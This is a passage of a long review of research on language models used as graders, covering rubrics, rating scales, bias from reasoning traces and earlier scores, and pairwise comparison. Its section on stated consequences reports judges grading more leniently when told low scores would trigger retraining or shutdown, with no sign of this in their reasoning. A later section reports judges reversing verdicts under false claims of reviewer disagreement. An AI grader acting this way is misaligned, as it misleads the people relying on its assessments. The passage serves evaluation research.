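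Changing the model altered the verdicts more than changing the prompt did. On average, two judges disagreed on 36.5 per cent of the ambiguous items when only the model differed, and on 17.5 per cent when only the prompt differed. The widest gap in leniency was between GPT-5.6 Terra, at 41.1 per cent, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 97.2 per cent. A Gemini model wrote the answers, which may have made Gemini 3.7 Flash more lenient.

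Reasoning effort made almost no difference. Accuracy was 96.5 per cent at the default, medium setting and 96.4 per cent at the low one, and leniency was 69.2 and 66.9 per cent. Vaugrante and Hagendorff therefore recommend cheap settings, including low effort and minimal prompts. But every judge had the reference answer and mostly had to compare answers with it. The result is therefore weak evidence about judges that have to solve a problem themselves, or about models with reasoning switched off. Verdicts at the two settings also differed on 13.5 per cent of the ambiguous items. There were no repeated runs at the same setting, so this could be ordinary variation between runs.

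### Criteria that need explaining

Most people and most models would agree on whether a trivia answer matches its reference, but they are less likely to agree on how surprising a story is. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues tested how much explanation a judge needs across 34 criteria from eight datasets. They compared three prompts, all without a reference answer. The first asked for an overall quality score, the second named a criterion such as "logicality", and the third defined the criterion and described what earns each score. The table shows the average correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings.

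| Judge | Quality in general | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

GPT-4 Turbo gained 0.054 when the prompt named the criterion, and only 0.001 more when the prompt also defined it. The paper reports an overall gain of at most 4 per cent from more detailed rubrics. The two smallest models gained more than that from the definitions, whereas in *Judging the Judges* more detail made the weaker judges less accurate. A likely reason for the difference is that the trivia judges in *Judging the Judges* had a reference answer and needed little further guidance, while these judges had to work out from the prompt what a score of 3 meant.

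The prompt's effect varied more between criteria than the averages show. A full rubric helped most with criteria about how engaging a text was, such as surprise and empathy. On one collection of generated stories, the correlation rose from 0.193 with the general prompt to 0.273 with the criterion named and 0.340 with the full rubric. For fluency, it stayed between 0.310 and 0.314 under all three prompts, presumably because the models had already learned what people consider fluent writing. For insightfulness, the full rubric lowered the correlation from 0.444 to 0.339.

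The largest gain was on harmlessness, where the correlation rose from 0.486 to 0.749 and then 0.928. This gain may be unreliable, because very few answers seem to have been rated for harmlessness. The researchers also scored texts by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the words are according to a model. These scores correlated perfectly with the human harmlessness ratings, which would be surprising for such different measures in a large sample.

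A more detailed rubric also won't help a judge that lacks the ability to apply it, such as one that fails to notice logical errors. GPT-4 Turbo's scores for the logical correctness of solutions had a correlation of 0.68 with people's scores, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B. Every judge except GPT-4 Turbo gave mostly high scores, even to solutions that people had marked as illogical.

Detailed instructions also helped more with toxicity, a disputed criterion, than with sentiment, a familiar one. In a second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their ten models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 or so for toxicity. They compared the scores with the average rating from 10 people (sentiment) or 15 people (toxicity) on a scale from 1 to 7. People agreed with each other more about sentiment than about toxicity. The longest prompt, which explained every point on the scale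 and gave more examples, cut the models' average error on toxicity from 0.68 points to 0.50, but on sentiment only from 0.39 to 0.36.

The examples probably account for some of this. The researchers took them from sentences that people had already rated, so the prompt showed how this group of raters used the scale, which no judge could have worked out from the word "toxicity". The tasks where detail helped differ most clearly from the others in needing this information. A judge can recognize sentiment or a matching answer without being told what it is, but it has to be told where a particular group of people draws the line between a 3 and a 4 for offensiveness.

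### The rating scale

Part of the benefit on toxicity came from fixing a confusing scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked for ratings in four formats and converted them all to a 1-to-7 scale.

| Scale in the prompt | Average bias, toxicity | Error per item, toxicity | Error per item, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 0 to 1, in decimals | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
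| 0 to 100 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Bias here is the gap between the judge's mean score and the human mean. On the scale from −3 to 3, the judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did. The researchers think this happened because 0 suggests "neutral", so a judge may give a 0 to an inoffensive sentence. But 0 is the middle of the scale and converts to a 4, which meant "moderately toxic" to the human raters. For sentiment, where 0 is the neutral point, the same scale caused no extra bias.

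Changing only the rating scale moved one judge's bias by 0.93 points. Longer prompts reduced the problem by explaining what each number meant. With the −3 to 3 scale included, the average bias on toxicity was 0.21 for the shortest prompt and 0.12 for the longest. Without that scale, the averages were 0.14 and 0.11. A long prompt is therefore less necessary when the scale is clear.

The finer scales gave smaller errors on both tasks, partly because an average of 10 or 15 human ratings is rarely a whole number. A judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 cannot match an average of 4.4, for example. G-Eval's weighted scores address the same problem in another way.

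No model was best under every combination of prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 came first on toxicity in four of the twelve combinations and ninth in two others. Averaging the scores of three judges based on different models, whose prompts and scales could also differ, reduced the average bias by 37 per cent for sentiment and 35 per cent for toxicity. When the three judges used the same prompt and scale, the reductions were 28 and 19 per cent.

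### Splitting and rewriting a rubric

An evaluator who already has a good rubric might try to improve it by breaking it into parts or having a model expand it. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tested five ways of using a rubric:

- **Single rubric:** the judge receives the experts' whole rubric and gives a score in one call.
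- **List of items:** the judge checks each required element in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
- **Split criteria:** a model divides the rubric into criteria and sub-criteria, and a program sets their weights.
- **Rewritten rubric:** a model expands the rubric with a role for the judge, more explicit rules and examples.
- **Optimised prompt:** a program called DSPy searches for instructions and examples that lower the grading error.

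The team used four sets of responses that experts had scored: school essays, replies to harmful requests (HarmBench), long answers about biology (BioTAQ) and records of AI agents ordering DNA (TwistDNA). The table shows how far the judges' scores were from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale, averaged over five judges. The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a smaller version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

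| Material | Single rubric | List of items | Split criteria | Rewritten rubric | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 12.9% | Not tested | 15.6% | 13.5% | 25.8% |
| HarmBench | 11.9% | Not tested | 25.7% | 45.4% | 20.5% |
| BioTAQ | 16.8% | 14.6% | Not tested | 18.2% | 21.5% |
| TwistDNA | 5.8% | 9.2% | Not tested | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on three of the four sets. RAND's headline figure is that the single rubric's error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of baseline judges, but those baselines were weaker models using the same rubric. On HarmBench, for example, GPT-4.1 had an error of 9.8 per cent and Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading, had 34.6 per cent. That comparison measures the benefit of a better model. The evidence for a simpler method is in the table, where the same five models used each method.

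The report's title could also mislead, because experts wrote both rubrics and made them detailed. The single essay rubric describes what earns each of six scores, and the BioTAQ rubric lists up to 22 required elements for a question. The results are evidence against having a model elaborate on such a rubric, but they provide little evidence about whether the experts' own detail was useful.

Some of the worst results seem to come from broken prompts. On TwistDNA, four of the five judges had the same error, 18.8 per cent, with the optimised prompt. Four different models would be unlikely to get the same error by grading each record separately, so the prompt probably led them to give nearly every record the same score. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimisation fitted the prompt too closely to its practice data. GPT-4.1 wrote the practice responses, another model scored them, and an expert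 corrected any scores that looked wrong, but the responses may not have resembled the real ones.

The list of items is the exception. On BioTAQ, checking items separately helped the weaker judges, reducing Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3 to 15.5 per cent and GPT-4o mini's from 17.5 to 14.8. GPT-4.1's error rose from 12.0 to 14.4, and GPT-4o's rose slightly. BioTAQ has only 48 answers, so most of these differences are within the margin of error, but they fit the idea that small models struggle to apply many requirements at once. On TwistDNA, where the rubric has a single scale for how far the agent got, the list made all five judges less accurate. The study did not include reasoning models, which may handle long lists better.

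### Rewriting a rubric with human labels

Prompt optimisation has worked better when people rated all the practice material. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) used customer-service conversations in German and English that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The judge rated 500 conversation turns in sequence, and at six points a program revised the judge's prompt using the human ratings of the turns so far. One method rewrote the rubric, and others chose rated examples to include or did both. The researchers compared each judge with one that kept its original prompt.

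They also changed the mix of conversations after turn 214, so that the typical human rating shifted abruptly. The table shows how far the error fell below that of the original prompt, with Gemma 4, an open model from Google, as the judge. Each figure is the median of three runs on one type of sequence.

| Method | Before the change | Just after | After the next revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
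| Rewriting the rubric | 59.2% | −11.0% | 16.0% | 38.6% |
| Choosing examples | 39.7% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% |

Before the change, the rewritten rubric removed more than half of the error. Just after the change, it did worse than the original prompt, and it recovered only as the program revised it with new ratings. The chosen examples gave a smaller benefit at first, but that benefit lasted through the change. A rubric written from one batch of answers may include assumptions about which scores are common in that batch, although Kleinkop and colleagues did not establish that this caused the drop.

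With GPT-5.4 nano as the judge, two of the rewritten rubrics also fell behind the original prompt just after the change and moved ahead by the end. The program immediately received a human rating for every turn, which few deployed systems could provide. With fewer or slower ratings, a judge would use an outdated rubric for longer before anyone noticed the loss of accuracy.

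## Reasoning traces, earlier scores and other added information

A judge may receive information besides grading standards and evidence about the answer. The tested model's output may include the reasoning that led to its answer. A system that sends text back for revision may show the judge the previous draft's score, and a prompt may describe the consequences of the judge's grades. Each of these can change the verdict even when the answer stays the same.

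### The tested model's reasoning

A judge could use the tested model's reasoning to find a mistake, or it could accept a wrong answer because the reasoning sounds plausible. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested which happens. Qwen3-8B answered 500 questions from each of several datasets, and ten models judged its answers twice, once with the reasoning and once without. The judges had no reference answers and gave their verdicts without reasoning first. To establish the ground truth, another model compared each answer with the dataset's answer key.

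On Natural Questions, 23.2 per cent of the answers were right. The table shows how access to the reasoning changed the judges' results. The balanced accuracy is calculated from the error rates in the paper.

| Judge | Answers passed | Agreement | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 58.2% → 33.2% | 0.67 → 0.55 |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 32.2% → 63.6% | 79.4% → 52.8% | 0.78 → 0.64 |
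| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 74.0% → 74.0% | 0.79 → 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 63.4% → 76.2% | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 75.8% → 84.0% | 0.81 → 0.74 |

The reasoning led the weaker judges to pass wrong answers. One question was who the girl is in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". The correct answer is Lisa Stelly, but Qwen3-8B's answer was Amanda Kessel. Its reasoning placed the song on the wrong album, described Kessel as a fan who had taken part in the video, and then included an assurance that this was right. Weak judges that read this reasoning accepted the answer.

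Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude agreed with the ground truth more often when they saw the reasoning, and concluded that strong judges can make good use of it. But both judges gained mainly by failing more answers, including right ones. Few answers were right, so a judge that failed every answer would have agreed with the ground truth 76.8 per cent of the time. Claude passed 91 per cent of the right answers without the reasoning and only 56 per cent with it, so its balanced accuracy fell, while DeepSeek's rose slightly.

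The opposite happened on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where 94 per cent of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 75.2 to 94.6 per cent when it could read the reasoning, but it then passed 99 per cent of the answers, and a judge that passed all of them would have scored 94.0. Qwen3-8B passed 12 of the 30 wrong answers without the reasoning and 26 with it.

A sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers removes this effect. On 140 answers to harder mathematics problems, half of them right, Qwen3-8B's agreement fell from 67.9 to 57.9 per cent when it read the reasoning, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.7 to 90.0. Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 52.9 to 63.6, so the reasoning did not harm every weak judge.

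Strong judges were much easier to mislead when a strong model had written the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46.4 per cent of the Natural Questions items right. Reading its reasoning lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 88.0 to 51.6 per cent and Claude's from 90.0 to 55.8 per cent. The other four judges in this test also lost accuracy. Evaluators usually want to grade the newest models, whose mistakes are likely to come with equally convincing reasoning. Judges that reason before giving a verdict might be harder to mislead, but the study did not test that.

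### Irrelevant facts inside the reasoning

To see what the judges were reacting to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, for example that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. This interrupted the argument without changing the answer. They then made some of the statements false, such as by changing 365 days to 100. The table shows the share of answers that each judge marked as correct, on a sample of Natural Questions where 44.8 per cent were right.

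| Judge | No reasoning | Original reasoning | Four true statements at the start | One of the four made false | Four true statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

With the irrelevant statements at the start, DeepSeek-V3.1 passed 1 per cent of the answers, so it must have failed nearly all of the correct ones. It seems to have graded the quality of the reasoning, although the prompt asked whether the answer was correct. The interruption had a larger effect than the false statement. The paper also describes factual errors in the reasoning as a critical signal, but adding more of them had no consistent effect. GPT-4o passed 23.4 per cent of the answers with the version that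 had the most errors, more than with the true statements.

A model can reach the right answer through a faulty argument, so its reasoning is imperfect evidence about the answer, even for a careful judge. If only the final answer matters, an evaluator can remove the reasoning before the judge sees it, as *HLE-Verified* does.

### Earlier scores and labels

When people estimate a quantity, a number they have just seen can pull their estimate towards it, even if they know that the number is random. Psychologists call this anchoring. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an earlier score has a similar effect on a judge. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

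- **No history:** the judge saw the task, the text and the rubric.
- **Revision:** the prompt also said that the text was a revision.
- **Earlier score:** the prompt added an attempt number and a previous score, which a program had chosen at random from below the pass mark.

The researchers repeated each combination 100 times at four levels of randomness. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 gave a usable score. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in the third condition than in the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1. Two of the three Llama judges hardly changed their scores, and the effect was weakest for code reviews.

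The term "anchoring" may not describe this effect well. On one creative text, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told the text was a revision and 4.36 when it also saw an earlier score. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, so GPT-4.1 may have reacted to the text having failed before rather than to the number. On a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27 points, which looks more like anchoring. The condition that showed an earlier score also added an attempt number, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the score.

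The team also tested the effect of showing GPT-4.1 an earlier label, using 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. People had sorted each message into one of three classes, and an older classifier had got about half of them right. GPT-4.1 then classified the messages again. Of the 222 the classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 when it saw only the message and 25 when it also saw the classifier's label, a drop of 48 per cent.

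Showing GPT-4.1 an earlier label also introduced errors. The researchers gave it a wrong label, presented as the earlier result, for each of the 219 messages that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these messages correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167, or 10.18 per cent. Some of the switches could be ordinary variation between runs, but its accuracy on the 219 messages also fell, from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent.

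Two possible remedies gave mixed results. The table compares GPT-4.1's ordinary prompt with one that requires step-by-step analysis and one that includes a warning to disregard earlier scores and other metadata. The first column of results comes from a single summary, and the other two from the 219 messages.

| Prompt | Change in score after an earlier score | Accuracy with no label | Accuracy with a wrong label |
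|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.43 | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | −0.63 | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Warning | −0.46 | 74.4% | 74.4% |

The warning prevented the loss of accuracy on these messages but did not reduce the effect on the summary score. Even with the warning, showing the old label cut the correction rate on messages the classifier had got wrong from 29.7 to 22.5 per cent. Step-by-step analysis increased the effect on the summary score. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore recommend leaving earlier scores out of the prompt wherever the workflow allows.

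Unlike the random scores in this experiment, an earlier score from a careful grader would contain information about the text, so it might still be useful. But a second score is usually meant to be independent of the first, and it cannot be if the judge has seen the first.

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

A judge can also see earlier grades when an evaluator puts many items through one conversation, which costs less than repeating the instructions for each item. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested the effect of earlier grades on 12 models, using three yes-or-no questions, which were whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each model judged 63 items both in a new conversation and after 5 to 50 earlier items. The earlier verdicts were 90 per cent "no", 90 per cent "yes" or evenly split.

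Conversation history changed the model's most common verdict in 15 per cent of cases. The figure was 29 per cent for code and 6 per cent for meals, possibly because "ready for use" is a vaguer standard than "healthy". Verdicts also shifted more on items where they had already varied between runs. Five earlier items had about as much effect as fifty, so splitting a long conversation into batches of ten would probably not reduce the effect.

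The direction of the change is less certain. Temkit concludes that judges tend to follow their earlier verdicts and that even an evenly split history pushes them towards "no". But under the paper's formula, its results mean all three kinds of history pushed judges towards "yes". A separate test of two models also found that both mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories raised the probability of "yes". The recommended remedy, a new conversation for each item, works in either case.

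### Stated consequences

A prompt may also tell the judge the consequences of its verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges mark the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four system prompts. The neutral prompt described the judge only as a helpful assistant. Each of the others added one consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be shut down, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

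The largest changes were on borderline answers, such as one that explains which household chemicals react dangerously but gives no safety advice. The table shows the share of these answers that each judge marked as unsafe. WildGuard is a set of adversarial requests similar to HarmBench.

| Judge | Requests from | Neutral | Retraining | Shutdown | Release to millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
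| Qwen2.5-72B | WildGuard | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | HarmBench | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | WildGuard | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | WildGuard | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

All three judges became more lenient on the HarmBench answers. The largest drop, from 33.1 to 23.3 per cent, came when DeepSeek-R1 was told that high scores would lead to the model's release. Gupta and colleagues had expected that prompt to make judges stricter, because passing a dangerous model would then do more harm. They suggest that any mention of high stakes makes a judge avoid conflict.

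The detailed results are mixed, although the paper calls the leniency consistent. Across all four types of response to the HarmBench and WildGuard requests, unsafe verdicts fell in 46 of 72 comparisons, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. On the WildGuard answers in the table, Qwen became slightly stricter under two of the prompts. The largest drop amounts to about 15 answers and came from a judge running at a setting that makes its verdicts vary between runs.

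The study has no control prompt with extra text of similar length that doesn't mention consequences. The judges may have reacted to the words "safety monitoring program" or the label "important context", neither of which was in the neutral prompt. Some of the leniency was also correct. Qwen wrongly marked 10.0 per cent of the safe HarmBench answers as unsafe under the neutral prompt and 7.3 per cent under each of the other prompts.

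Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences. They found none in 4,560 judgements and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal this bias. But their search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should turn up by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so a count of zero may mean that the search did not work.

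### Additions that suggest a verdict

Judges react much less to extra text that is irrelevant to the grade than to text that disputes it. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine models on borderline items involving safety, toxicity, political answers and the detection of AI-written text. Repeating the request, adding 64 random characters to the prompt or swapping the order of two arguments changed an average of 2 to 9 per cent of verdicts, depending on the judge. When the researchers replied to a verdict by claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed with it, the judges immediately changed about 27 per cent of their verdicts.

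The false claim about reviewers contained no more evidence than the random characters did, but it indicated which verdict to give. An earlier failing score also does this, as does reasoning that argues for the tested model's answer. Irrelevant documents don't indicate a verdict, and they lowered a judge's accuracy by only a few points when the right source was also in the prompt. Added information is therefore more likely to do harm if someone could guess the grade from it without reading the answer.

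This rule does not explain every result. An evenly split history suggests neither verdict, but it moved Temkit's judges almost as much as a history of mostly "no" verdicts. The notice about release to millions of users was, if anything, a reason for more caution, but the judges mostly became more lenient.

How well a judge resists meaningless changes also does not predict how well it resists suggestion. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest of the nine judges when the changes were meaningless, changing only 2 per cent of its verdicts, but it changed 44 per cent under sustained pressure. The form of the verdict also mattered. A mild expression of doubt immediately reversed 14 per cent of two-way verdicts, such as safe or unsafe, but moved only 0.5 per cent of scores on a five-point scale by two points or more.

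When judges changed their verdicts under scripted pressure, 56 to 63 per cent of the changes were away from the correct label. The paper presents this as evidence that pressure corrupts judgement. But if a judge is right on 60 per cent of borderline items, reversing its verdicts at random would also make about 60 per cent of the changes wrong. The result does show that the judges were not using the challenge to find their own mistakes. The rates would be lower on ordinary items, and most judges never receive a reply to their verdict.

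Some additions carry useful information without pointing to a grade. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tested 13 safety judges with explanations of recent slang and events, such as one saying that "Bombakhalas" describes something crazy that is about to finish. On 194 prompts containing such terms, the explanations raised the judges' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06 on average. When the researchers shuffled the explanations so that each prompt came with an irrelevant one, most judges' scores hardly changed.

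The explanations worked best when the judge had no existing interpretation of the words. Adding the explanation changed 38 per cent of verdicts on a prompt that used "LeBron" as a sexual euphemism. It changed none on a prompt containing "learn Chinese", an insult aimed at athletes who play badly, perhaps because the ordinary meaning also made sense in the sentence.

The same firmness makes it hard to get safety judges to apply a different standard. In one test, the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe" so that any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. In another, they counted even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe. On a multilingual set of prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15 per cent of their verdicts under these definitions, but they changed only about 5 per cent.

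The judges could follow unfamiliar definitions that did not conflict with their training. Most correctly applied an invented rule that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. When the researchers kept the two changed definitions but called the classes "1" and "2", without mentioning safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as they had with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". An evaluator whose policy differs from the usual one may therefore get verdicts closer to that policy by using neutral labels and converting them to "safe" and "unsafe" afterwards.

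## Comparing two answers head to head

Instead of grading one answer at a time, a judge can read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A typical comparison has five steps:

1. A program puts the request and both answers, labelled A and B, into the judge's prompt.
2. The judge picks A or B, or declares a tie if the prompt allows one.
3. The program swaps the two answers and asks again.
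4. The program combines the two verdicts into one result.
5. After many requests, it turns the results into a ranking of the models.

Evaluators combine the two verdicts in different ways. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only when the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. In *Improving Few-Step Language Flows with Untied Self-Conditioning* (2026), the judge also rates the difference as slight or large, and a large difference counts three times as much. If the judge rates an answer much better in one order and slightly worse in the other, that answer wins under the second rule but not under the first.

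The simplest ranking uses win rates, with a tie often counting as half a win. Many leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model instead, as do Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*. It gives each model i a strength θᵢ, so that:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two equally strong models each win half the time. A strength gap of 1 gives the stronger model a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. A program finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. A model that wins half its comparisons against strong opponents therefore ranks above one that wins half against weak opponents.

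### Position bias

The swap in step 3 is meant to expose position bias, a preference for answers in one place in the prompt. In an invented example of how much this bias can hide, a judge sees 100 pairs of answers in both orders, and each pair has one better answer.

| What the judge picks | Pairs | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The better answer both times | 60 | 120 |
| Whichever answer comes first | 30 | 30 |
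| The worse answer both times | 10 | 0 |

Averaged over both orders, the judge is right in 150 of 200 verdicts, or 75 per cent. Its consistent accuracy, the share of pairs it gets right in both orders, is only 60 per cent. The gap is half the share of pairs on which the judge picks whichever answer is in a given position, first or second, in both orders.

The same arithmetic works on published results. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell if a chatbot appropriately uses what it knows about a user. Its five judges were right 89.0 per cent of the time, averaged over both orders, and chose the same answer in both orders on 90.5 per cent of pairs. Subtracting half of the remaining 9.5 per cent from 89.0 gives a consistent accuracy of about 84 per cent.

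Position bias remains common in 2026. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot replies containing advertisements, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts an average of 31.4 per cent of the time when the two replies swapped places, and the most consistent judge did so 24.4 per cent of the time. Some judges do much better. Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured neither position by more than a fraction of a point on MT-Bench.

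The bias also changes with the material. Brocai and Becker had judges compare school texts for ease of reading and student essays for quality. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, each about a tenth of the article's length. The table shows how often several judges changed their verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped, and how many of those changes came from choosing whichever answer came first.

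| Judge | Texts compared | Contradictions | Favouring the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | School texts | 20% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Student essays | 27% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | School texts | 22% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Student essays | 21% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | Summaries placed after the article | 27% | 57% |
| GPT-5-mini | Summaries placed before the article | 49% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries placed after the article | 53% | 98% |
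| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries placed before the article | 33% | 22% |

GPT-5.4-mini nearly always favoured the first answer on school texts and the second on essays. With the summaries, most judges favoured whichever summary was placed next to the article. An evaluator therefore cannot measure a judge's position bias on one benchmark and subtract it on another. Within a dataset, some judges strongly favour one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same position in both orders on 795 pairs of summaries, and chose the second position in 794 of them.

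Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they cannot tell which answer is better. Their test gives this little support, since the pairs with contradictory verdicts were hardly more alike in wording than the others. But two summaries can share most of their words and still differ in quality. Brocai and Becker's results, which use human ratings of quality, do support the idea. On school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 96 per cent of the pairs that people rated furthest apart and on 66 per cent of the pairs they rated closest.

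*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how answer order affects win rates. Four judges compared the answers of 12 systems with those of GPT-4o-mini in both orders, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. In 53 published comparisons that Anand collected, the median gain in win rate was 7.0 points. Only 15.9 per cent of the audited papers that used a judge to compare systems controlled the order of the answers.

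The contrast between 8.6 and 7.0 points is somewhat unfair to those papers, because when an old and a new system both face the same opponent from the same position, the part of the position advantage they share cancels out. The part that varies between systems does not cancel, and it was large, with the advantage having a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. Showing each pair in both orders corrects for both parts.

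### Differences that scores miss

The main argument for comparing two answers directly is that their separate scores are often tied. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to chat requests from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different scores. GPT-5 then compared 7,000 pairs of these answers directly, and Landesberg checked both methods against quality labels that came with the data.

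| | Separate scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy, with a tie as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The last row measures how much a user would benefit from letting the judge choose between the two answers. Choosing at random achieves 0 per cent of the possible gain, and always choosing the better answer achieves 100.

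GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where the labels favoured one. When it compared the answers directly, it picked the better one in 78.5 per cent of these pairs, from 66.3 per cent where the labels were close to 94.1 per cent where they were far apart. It could evidently detect many differences that its scores did not show. Comparison produced few ties partly because the prompt allowed one only if the answers were "truly indistinguishable".

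*PersEvalBench* shows the same trade-off with a scale from 1 to 5. The better answer scored higher in 63.0 per cent of pairs, the two answers tied in 35.9 per cent, and the worse answer scored higher in only about 1 per cent. Comparison picked the better answer in 89 per cent of pairs and the worse one in 11 per cent. Counting each tie as half right raises scoring to 81 per cent, still below comparison. An evaluator who can send tied pairs to a person might still prefer scoring, because it rarely ranked the worse answer higher.

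Comparison also makes judges agree more about which systems are better. Anand separates the variation in judges' results into several parts, including real differences between systems (σₛ²) and disagreement between judges about particular systems (σₛⱼ²). With a single judge and an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of the results approaches:

σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²)

Adding questions averages out other kinds of noise but leaves σₛⱼ² unchanged, which limits how reliable the results can be. This limit was 0.798 when six current judges scored answers to MT-Bench questions from 0 to 5. It was 0.986 for comparisons with a fixed opponent, but that figure comes from only 11 systems and four judges. Reliability here means that another judge would give similar results, which could still be wrong.

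Comparison's advantage is less certain when the judge has to choose among more than two answers. Landesberg also had judges pick the best of four, either by scoring each answer or by comparing all six pairs. On 100 requests, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26.2 per cent of the possible gain with scores and 12.3 per cent with comparisons. On 40 requests, GPT-5 achieved 79.8 per cent with scores and 68.6 per cent with comparisons. Comparisons used more than twice as many tokens in both tests. Comparison did better in an analysis of 3,741 requests, with 51.3 per cent against 20.7 per cent for scoring, but that analysis lacked some of the pairs for nearly every request.

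### Differences that comparisons invent

Comparing two answers can also magnify differences that should not matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this using four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges. They first recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred, both when it compared them directly and when it scored each separately from 1 to 7. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing the facts or correcting any mistakes.

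The rewriting reversed about 35 per cent of the preferences from comparisons and 9 per cent of those from scores. The figures were almost the same for all three styles, and the large judges were no more resistant than the small ones. The researchers had averaged the comparisons over both orders of the answers, so position bias does not explain the difference.

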